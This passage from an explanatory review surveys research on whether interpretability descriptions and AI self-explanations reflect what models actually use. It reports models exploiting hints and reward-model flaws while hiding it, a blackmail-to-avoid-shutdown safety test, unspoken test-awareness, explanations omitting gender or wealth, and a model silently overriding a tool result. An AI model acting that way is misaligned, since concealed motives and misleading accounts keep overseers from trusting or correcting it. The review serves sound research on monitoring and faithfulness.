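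This is strong evidence of a gap between what a probe can read and what a model outputs, but it does not involve an intervention. The probe reads the hidden state after the model has processed a proposed answer. Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, so the information may not have been available when the model was writing its own answer. That can't explain the whole gap, because the probe still did better when the researchers showed the model the proposed answer and asked whether it was true. However, the probe had also been trained on labelled answers to the same kinds of question, which gave it an advantage.

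Studies of several models also suggest that the gap between the information that can be decoded from a model and the information it uses varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model links a concept to the broader category it belongs to. The category could be decoded from all four models. Directions for the category substantially affected the output of two Llama models but had much weaker effects in Qwen3 14B, even though decoding accuracy was reasonable there.

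There is less evidence about commercial models, because outsiders can't inspect them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *World Properties without World Models* (2026), they also found that the corresponding directions influence what the model writes. That paper questions whether the directions represent emotions or only the words that tend to accompany them, though it doesn't dispute their influence. Claude's original stories weren't available, so the paper's experiments repeated the procedure on new ones. Averages of fixed word vectors, which involve no language model, reproduced most of the evidence that had come from reading emotions from the model. An intervention can therefore show that a direction affects the output without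 showing what information the direction carries.

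## Does a description of a model's internal state explain its behaviour?

After finding a direction that affects the output, researchers still have to work out what it represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead takes an activation from one layer of a language model and produces a few phrases of English about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to several Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They call these texts explanations, but "descriptions" is a safer word because a text can match an activation without showing why the model behaved as it did.

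### From an activation to English and back

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it into a more compact form. In an NLA, the compact form is English text. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and save an activation h from one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Give h to the verbalizer, a second copy of the model. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation, and h takes the place of the vector for one token in the prompt. The verbalizer sees h but not the text that produced it.
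3. Give the description to the reconstructor, a third copy that keeps only the layers up to the one h came from. It reads the description and outputs a vector ĥ.
4. Measure the squared distance between h and ĥ. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that lead to small errors.

Exact copies of the model are a bad starting point for training, because a model that has never been given an activation in place of a word writes nonsense about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing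 close to what it had learned from the summaries.

The standard score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

E is an average over many activations, and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Training on the summaries alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not give more weight to the parts of an activation that affect the output. Suppose an activation consists of two unrelated numbers with variances of 9 and 1, and the model's output depends only on the second. A description that conveys the first exactly and omits the second still has an FVE of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

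### A code that describes nothing

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from a text shows only that the text identifies the activation. They imagine a description that lists words which activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The word list may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the added claim about what the state does could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

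Suppose a model has four possible internal states, each of which makes it end a line of verse with a different word.

| Internal state | Word the model writes | Description in code A | Description in code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | rabbit | blue | It will write "mouse" |
| (0, 1) | mouse | green | It will write "rabbit" |
| (−1, 0) | habit | red | It will write "house" |
| (0, −1) | house | yellow | It will write "habit" |

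With either code, a reconstructor that has learned the table recovers all four states exactly, so the FVE is 1. This is true even though Code A doesn't describe any of the states and Code B describes every one incorrectly, in fluent English.

The same is true of any NLA. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and π any rule that exchanges descriptions one for one. If the verbalizer applies π and the reconstructor reverses it, then

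R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstruction is unchanged, so the reconstruction error is unchanged too. If the descriptions are true, something other than that error must have made them true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require readable or meaningful text, so they rely on the initial summaries and the penalty to keep it that way. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while the FVE went up, much as in code A. To check the finished NLAs for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code like A. These tests can't detect a code like B, because a French sentence about a mouse would still lead the reconstructor to the "rabbit" state.

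A wholesale swap like code B is unlikely in an NLA that started from mostly sensible summaries. The more realistic worry is a causal claim attached to an accurate description of the topic. Šekrst and Geld overstate the problem when they conclude that the reconstruction score is "completely insensitive" to such claims. As they accept elsewhere in the paper, a causal claim can move the reconstructed vector, and the score depends on that vector's distance from the original. A false claim can therefore lower the score, but only if its wording moves the vector further from the original.

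Even a true description of what a state contains would not be enough to explain the model's behaviour. In the small adding network described earlier, the first cell holds i + j. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the text "the first two numbers add up to 3" is true and lets a reconstructor recover the cell's value exactly. But it doesn't explain the network's output, because the cell has no effect on that output.

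### Errors in the descriptions

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" but warns that the descriptions can be wrong. Some errors are easy to catch by comparing a description with the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 make this comparison for Claude Opus 4.6's natural language autoencoder (NLA). Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

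The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones, though both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld think this ordering shows that the reconstructor rewards closeness and not truth. But a measure of accuracy that gave partial credit for near misses would produce the same ordering. The flat error rate is better evidence for their view. Every deleted claim was about the input text, so the test doesn't cover claims about what a state does.

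The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it may also infer plausible details that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read its output for themes, to trust claims more when they recur at neighbouring tokens, and to confirm findings with other methods.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

One of those methods is to edit a description and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into an intervention. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 continued the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break kept mentioning a rabbit, which suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme before writing the second line. (The description also quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt.)

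Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's real activation:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

h ← h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the length of the push relative to the length of the activation. Once α reached 0.5, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

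This result rules out something like code B for these words. If the reconstructor had linked "mouse" to states that produce "rabbit", the edit would not have produced mice. The result also shows that the direction can affect the rhyme, but not that the original activation caused the model to write "rabbit". The push was large, at half the length of the activation, and an edit can create an effect through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The researchers also note that the push might make "mouse" more likely in general, whatever the model had planned.

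Replacing the activation is a more direct test of whether the model used it. When the researchers replaced the whole activation in Opus 4.6 with the vector reconstructed from the edited description, rescaled to the original length, the model's behaviour didn't change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used a layer that earlier research had linked to planning. It may have had no effect in Opus because the plan matters more at another layer or is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction is too inaccurate. The evidence that the model used the described state is therefore much stronger for Haiku than for Opus.

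In a second experiment, the edit did not contain the desired output. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", and steered the model with the difference. This produced more odd answers than random steering did, and every answer was still a number.

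The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so a general boost to the edited words can't explain the change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the change as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards some output, could respond to the edit in the same way. The experiment supports the causal claim better than it supports calling the state a "belief". The result is also fragile, because the model's answers depended on small details of the prompt and the behaviour didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

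### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Šekrst and Geld contrast reconstruction with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their attribution graph, a map of which internal features contributed to which others, showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

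If the "Texas" label had been wrong, the swap would probably not have produced the capital of California. The edit specified only a state, so the model still had to get from the state to its capital. This is good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate step about the state. The swap doesn't test the earlier step from Dallas to Texas. One could test that step by changing the city in the question and checking which feature becomes active.

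The features belong to a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute that researchers train to imitate Claude and design so that they can inspect its parts. Two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so a good imitation may still have parts that correspond to nothing in the original. Šekrst and Geld accept that this problem is smaller here than it might seem, because the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model. A misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that then fail to appear. It is still uncertain whether "Texas" is a distinct part of Claude's computation or only a convenient unit in the substitute's.

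Attribution graphs also take a lot of human work for each prompt, and NLAs can help target that work by suggesting what to look for. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it had worked out beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, since features for the precomputed answer outweighed those for the tool's result.

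Šekrst and Geld propose making such checks routine. A researcher would edit the causal part of a description and see whether the reconstructed vector changes. If it doesn't, the claim should be labelled as unsupported by the score. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the original and edited vectors and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. This would catch many false claims with little effort, but successful steering would still show only that a state can produce the behaviour.

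### Suspicions the model doesn't mention

Anthropic particularly wants to use NLAs to find things that a model represents but doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. In a safety test where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, it declined without mentioning any suspicion, but one NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to Anthropic, descriptions showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users agreed to share.

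Nobody can directly observe a model's suspicion that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions changed when the suspicion should have changed. The descriptions generally showed signs of awareness more often in tests than in real use. These signs never became more common when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, though several of the differences were within noise. They also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness.

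Šekrst and Geld object that a state encoding something else, such as the artificial style of test prompts, would produce the same results in all three checks. Their objection is strongest for the first two. Style is a less likely explanation for the third, because its steering directions came from comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that didn't. But that check shows only that the verbalizer can detect a signal about testing when researchers add one. None of the three checks shows that suspicion affected what Claude did. To show that in the blackmail test, researchers would need to suppress the suspicion and see whether Claude then made a different choice.

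A description that doesn't mention suspicion is weak evidence that the model has none. On the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions mentioned suspicion less often than Claude's own writing did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, which may partly explain the gap, but even tokens next to an explicit statement of suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it.

Šekrst and Geld also point out that the advice to confirm descriptions by other means is hardest to follow for hidden beliefs and aims, where no one knows the right answer. Anthropic's auditing experiment avoided this problem by training a motive into the model, so the researchers knew what the auditors should find. They trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its responses, and to hide that it was doing so. Automated auditors without access to the training data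 found this motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% with other tools. The NLA's descriptions gave useful leads, but most audits still failed. Researchers studying a model in ordinary use don't have a known motive to check against, but they can still test whether changing the relevant state changes the model's behaviour.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work with quicker results. One reason, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less text to monitor. Anthropic was monitoring models in use with systems built on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team did not yet consider these tools reliable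 enough to be a main line of defence.

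## Do a model's own explanations name what it used?

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a fluent reply. Asking doesn't require access to the weights or a second network to translate activations, so for many commercial models a self-explanation is the only explanation users get. The model may explain its answer afterwards, or it may write out its reasoning before answering, called a chain of thought.

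*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) uses "explanatory faithfulness" to mean that an explanation reflects how the model made its decision. It reserves "causal faithfulness" for explanations that meet this condition and also contain reasoning that the answer depends on. This use of "causal" is narrower than in Lyu and colleagues' survey, where every faithful explanation has to report causes. An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it, but it may still name everything that influenced it. An answer may also depend on every step of a written argument that never mentions what led the model to make that argument.

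### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a test of explanatory faithfulness that needs only a model's inputs and outputs:

1. Run the model on a text and record its answer.
2. Insert a word or short phrase and run the model again.
3. If the answer changes, check whether the new explanation mentions the insertion. If it doesn't, count the explanation as unfaithful.

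In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered that the hypothesis might or might not be true, because "Not all men are tall." When the hypothesis became "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered that it contradicted the premise. Its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the colour.

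Researchers trained small T5 models (transformers that turn one text into another) to give both answers and explanations on three tasks. For each test question, they tried up to 32 insertions. Half were random adjectives and adverbs, and the other half came from a network trained to suggest words that would change the answer. For 31% to 59% of the questions, depending on the model and task, at least one insertion changed the answer but did not appear in the explanation.

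The researchers were searching for failures and would have found more by trying more insertions, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful. They also concede that an inserted word may change an answer indirectly, by making the model attend to another part of the text. The explanation might then correctly name that other part.

Their second test checks sufficiency by turning the explanation into a new input, on which the model should give the same answer. One model answered that it did not follow that some people were having a chat, with the explanation "just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". Given only the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", it answered that the hypothesis did follow. On a task about spotting nonsensical sentences, up to 40% of the explanations failed this test.

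### Mentioning only what mattered

A model could always pass the insertion test by copying the whole input into its explanation, because the copy would include the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues point out that a useful explanation has to leave out what didn't matter. They also object that the test treats influence as all or nothing, so an insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as influential, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not.

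To fix this, they also include insertions that had little effect. For each insertion, they measure how far the answer probabilities moved (the total variation distance) and record whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The score is the correlation between the two, which is high when explanations mention influential words and omit the rest.

The calculation is easiest to follow if influence is also a yes-or-no matter. Suppose we make 100 insertions and get these invented results:

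| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | 20 | 10 |
| The word didn't change the answer | 10 | 60 |

The correlation is then

φ = (20 × 60 − 10 × 10) / √(30 × 70 × 30 × 70) = 1,100 / 2,100 ≈ 0.52

The original test uses only the top row, where 10 of 30 explanations, or 33%, are unfaithful. Suppose another model mentions 90% of inserted words, whatever their effect. The top row becomes 27 and 3, and the bottom row 63 and 7. Unfaithfulness on the original test drops to 10%, but the correlation is (27 × 7 − 3 × 63) / … = 0, so a mention is no evidence that the word mattered.

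Something close to this happened with real models. The table shows results for Llama 2 70B when it explained its answers afterwards.

| Task | Influential words missing from the explanation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Spotting the nonsensical sentence | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for common-sense questions look best in the first column of results and worst in the second, because they tend to repeat large parts of the question. The human-written examples that the researchers used to prompt the model were long for this task, so part of the difference comes from the model imitating their style.

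The correlation still doesn't account for what an explanation claims about a word. "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny" and "It makes no difference that the horses are joyous" both count as mentions. Each insertion was also a single adjective or adverb, and some made the sentence odd.

### Concepts instead of words

The same kind of test works for whole concepts, such as an applicant's gender. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When only the applicants' genders were swapped, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

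To find such patterns without knowing in advance what to look for, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept is

effect = average of D(P′ ‖ P)

where P is the model's distribution of answers to the original question, P′ is the distribution for an altered version, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. They also recorded how often the model's explanations implied that the concept had influenced the answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between effects and mention rates across its concepts.

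One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to answer who is generally incompetent. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
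| How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0% |

The plain correlation of these figures is −0.5. The researchers report −0.34 because their statistical model also uses data from the other questions to make the estimates more stable. GPT-4o almost always answered that nobody could tell, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help, so the ambiguity can't have been the whole reason. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model decline to judge people when a question mentions their social status, and that its explanations hide this.

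On 30 questions about social bias, the average faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The uncertainty intervals overlap heavily, so the study doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 was the most faithful. A higher score also wouldn't make GPT-3.5's explanations safer, because they more often left out the influence of social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out the influence of caution. In a medical case about a patient who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth of the effect.

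Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, 2026) ran a simpler test on six models with 150 medical exam questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. Deletions changed right answers less often (21.2%) than wrong ones (39.8%). The researchers infer that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

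A more ordinary explanation is redundancy. A case description usually contains several findings that point to the same diagnosis, so deleting one may not change the answer. Deleting single words has the same problem. Redundancy should be most common in easy questions, which models also tend to get right. The wrong answers may include many where the model nearly chose another option, so that any edit could change the answer. Consistent with this, models that gave less consistent answers when asked the same question ten times also changed their answers more often after deletions. The 23.3% is therefore weak evidence that the other concepts played no part.

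### Hints that go unmentioned

The most discussed experiments add a hint, rather than a neutral word, to a question. They test reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. If these chains of thought show what determines the answers, people could monitor them for bad reasoning.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave two such models multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Training that rewarded right answers raised these rates modestly at first, then stopped helping. When the researchers trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned reward, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

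Young extended the experiment to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table covers the five kinds of hint that add text to the question.

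| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
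| Someone got this option from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Sonnet's judgement, the overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained almost none of the variation.

How often models acknowledge hints therefore depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. When the hint is a professor's opinion, the two methods differ by 43 points. A chain of thought might note that a professor favours option B, claim to check the options independently, and then settle on B. A search for phrases counts this as disclosure, but a judge assessing whether the reasoning relies on the professor's opinion may not. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, against 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model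 and a more generous judge, so the higher score doesn't show that the model became more faithful.

Some switches may also be accidental. Moving the target option to first place, a sixth kind of hint that adds no text, produced only 186 switches. If accidents are about that common, they could account for over a quarter of the 650 switches in the first row, and a faithful explanation need not mention a hint that didn't influence the answer. Even after subtracting 186 from the 650, the models acknowledged the hint in only about half of the remaining switches.

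Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression. But the models may have given short replies that didn't mention the hint simply because the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer.

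A chain of thought that omits a hint may still describe real steps. For example, a professor's opinion that the answer is B might lead a model to look for arguments for B, and those arguments might then produce the answer. The text would be incomplete, but the answer would still depend on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends this possibility, and warns that checking for mentions can also mislead when a text refers to a hint that played no part in the reasoning. To find out whether the steps matter, researchers have to change them and see whether the answer changes.

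### Editing the reasoning

In an earlier study of Claude models, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them, or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. If a model still gives 3! as 6 after someone changes its working to say 8, its answer didn't depend on that line. But the model may not have needed the working for such an easy question, as Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) point out in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. It might still rely on written steps for questions it can't answer without them.

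Another drawback of free text is that nobody can say exactly what answer an edited argument should lead to. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the written intermediate step into the answer. In one task, a model grades chemistry answers by marking each rubric item true or false and adding up the points for the true ones. Suppose the items are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and the model marks only the first two true and gives a grade of 5. If the researchers change the second item to false and ask for the grade again, it should be 3.

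The paper reports two scores. C is the fixed rule, m is the model's own intermediate step, and y is its answer. An asterisk marks the edited versions.

F_ID = share of cases in which y = C(m)

F_Strong = share of cases in which y = C(m) and y* = C(m*)

A high F_ID means that the answers usually agree with the model's own intermediate steps. This could happen even if the model worked out both separately from the question. F_Strong also requires the answer to follow the edit, so it can never be higher than F_ID. Here are the results for two of the 12 models:

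| Task | Qwen 3 32B: F_ID | Qwen 3 32B: F_Strong | Llama 3.1 70B: F_ID | Llama 3.1 70B: F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Checking claims against sub-questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Checking statements against a table | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Predicting what a program outputs | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The largest model, Qwen 3 235B, had the largest drop in the study, from 0.74 to 0.16 on the programming task, where the intermediate step was a line-by-line record of the program's variables. The program was still in the prompt, so a capable model could ignore the altered record and work out the output from the code. The large models followed the edits much more often on the grading task, where a model can hardly find the right grade without adding up the rubric.

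A model that ignores an edited step may be correcting an obvious error, since the edit often contradicts the rest of the prompt. To test this, Somov and colleagues told two smaller models that someone might have altered the intermediate step and that they should trust it over everything else. The results were inconsistent. For Qwen 3 8B, the strongest wording raised F_Strong from 0.52 to 0.63 on grading but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 on checking claims. Confusion about what to trust is therefore probably not the only reason models ignore edited steps.

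Some models may also have trouble applying the rule. In another experiment, the models passed the intermediate step to a software tool that applied the rule for them, and the gap between the two scores fell below 0.03 in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty with the calculation, except on the programming task, where they think the models had been bypassing the written record. However, the tool changes what the experiment measures, because the model only has to copy the edited step and the tool guarantees that the answer follows from it. This is a good way to build a system whose answers depend on a visible step, but it doesn't show that the model would use that step without the tool.

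The models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. But the corrections apply only to questions on which the model had already made an error, and these are probably harder than the others.

### Consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with one another, so at best they show that the model is self-consistent. A model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes, and the two could still agree. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests often gave different results, which suggests that they don't all measure the same property.

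Passing such a test doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, but failing one is more informative. If inserting "blue" changes the answer, the word is a cause of that answer however the network is built, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the model's answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It calculates these contributions using Shapley values, which average the change in an output when a word is added to many different subsets of the other words. The score is higher when the two sets of contributions are more similar. If "great" contributes most to a sentiment label but "movie" contributes most to the explanation, the score is low. Parcalabescu and Frank still call this a measure of self-consistency, though one closer to the model's workings.

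Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, go further inside with activation patching. They replace a few words so that the model's answer changes, then restore the original hidden states one position and layer at a time. For each state, they record how much the restoration raises the probability of the original answer, and how much it raises the probability of the original explanation. This gives two tables of effects, Cₐ for the answer and Cₑ for the explanation, and the score is their cosine similarity:

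causal faithfulness = (Cₐ · Cₑ) / (‖Cₐ‖ ‖Cₑ‖)

The score depends on the pattern of effects, not their overall size. If restoring three states has effects of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 on the answer and 0.3, 0.1 and 0 on the explanation, the score is a perfect 1. Yeo and colleagues' "causal faithfulness" differs from Siegel and colleagues' because the models here explained their answers after giving them. The table gives scores out of 100 for Google's Gemma 2 models on common-sense questions.

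| Model | CC-SHAP | Patching score |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 62 | 13 |
| 2B, chat version | 74 | 25 |
| 9B | 35 | 18 |
| 9B, chat version | 89 | 39 |
| 27B | 40 | 34 |
| 27B, chat version | 15 | 37 |

The chat versions have higher patching scores than the base versions at every size, and Yeo and colleagues conclude that the training that turns a base model into an assistant makes its explanations more faithful. But the base models' prompts included three worked examples and the chat models' prompts included none, which could explain some of the difference. The two measures also conflict on the largest chat model, which has the lowest CC-SHAP score but nearly the highest patching score. Yeo and colleagues distrust CC-SHAP because it relies on out-of-distribution inputs.

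Neither measure takes into account what the explanation claims. A model could draw on the same input words and hidden states to write either "The suit is the wrong colour" or "The colour of the suit made no difference." Both sentences might score well, though only one could be true. An explanation can also come from a different internal process than the answer and still be true, if it correctly describes the process behind the answer. Similar patterns of effects are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness, although very different patterns would be a reason for suspicion.

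### Predicting the model's other answers

The most favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which judges explanations by their predictive value. A model might judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Another language model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will answer about a patient who differs in one or two respects. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

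gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The study used real records from seven datasets, 7,000 pairs of questions, five predictors and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11% and 37%. The average gain was 43% for diabetes questions but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

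Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if its writer knows nothing about the model. The researchers therefore replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Models explained | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
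| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were consistently better than outsiders', which the study presents as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. This seems right, but the advantage is small. Outsiders' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so the predictors mostly learned how a capable model would reason about such a case, and only a little about the specific model.

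Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the explanation would have expected it to let the car continue again.

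Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, are more sceptical. They call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful" because models have no access to the processes that produce their answers, being asked for an explanation can change the answer, and models tend to flatter users and make things up. They also distrust the usual tests, because language models can give different answers to the same question or react to a missing comma. Inserting a word might therefore change an answer for a reason that no explanation could sensibly report.

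Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that models have no access to their own processes is too strong if models explain themselves even slightly better than outsiders do. A reasoning model might have this advantage because it has seen its own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one, had an advantage too. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't address this evidence because they leave out tests of prediction, which they consider rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

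Their worry about inconsistent answers is better founded. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates that even a predictor who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would achieve a gain of only 78%, because the model's answers vary. Qwen's explanations achieved 36%, so inconsistency accounts for some of the shortfall but not most of it. The positive results are also averages over questions where the models had no obvious incentive to give misleading explanations. They justify some confidence that self-explanations are informative about a model in general, but not confidence in any particular explanation, especially on moral questions.

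### Training models to name what mattered

If models omit influential factors from their explanations, developers might train them to include them. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried two training methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, again inserting random words. They balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the model's answer.

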